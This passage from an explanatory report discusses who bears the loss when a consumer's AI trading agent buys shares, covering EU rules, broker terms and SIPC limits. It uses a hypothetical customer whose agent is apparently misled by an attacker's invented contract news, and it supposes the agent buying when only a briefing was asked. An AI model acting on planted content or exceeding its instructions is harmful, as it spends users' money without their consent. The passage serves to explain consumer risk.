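The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented in November 2026, deals directly with agents that buy for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet certain criteria, such as a maximum price. This choice would suit Ann well, but the provision excludes financial services.

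### Who bears the loss

If Ann's agent buys X with a valid token, she will probably bear the loss under the terms she accepted. All five companies in Finder's comparison place the risk of an agent's investment decisions on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a US brokerage fails and assets go missing, but it doesn't cover a bad purchase in an account at a healthy firm.

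Customers may not expect this. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools.

The terms don't settle every legal question. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by US lawyers, predicts that the agent's developer, the platform and the user will dispute who is responsible when an agent causes harm. It also notes that fraud and manipulation cases often depend on intent, which is hard to establish when an autonomous system made the decision. Intent would be easier to establish in Ann's case, because the attacker invented the contract to sell shares at a higher price. But finding the attacker would be difficult, and Ann might not recover her $45 even if the attacker were found.

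Ann's position against the broker would depend partly on what she asked the agent to do. Robinhood says its support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. If Ann asked for a briefing and the agent bought X, that comparison would support her complaint. If she told it to buy on contract news, the comparison would show that it followed her instructions.
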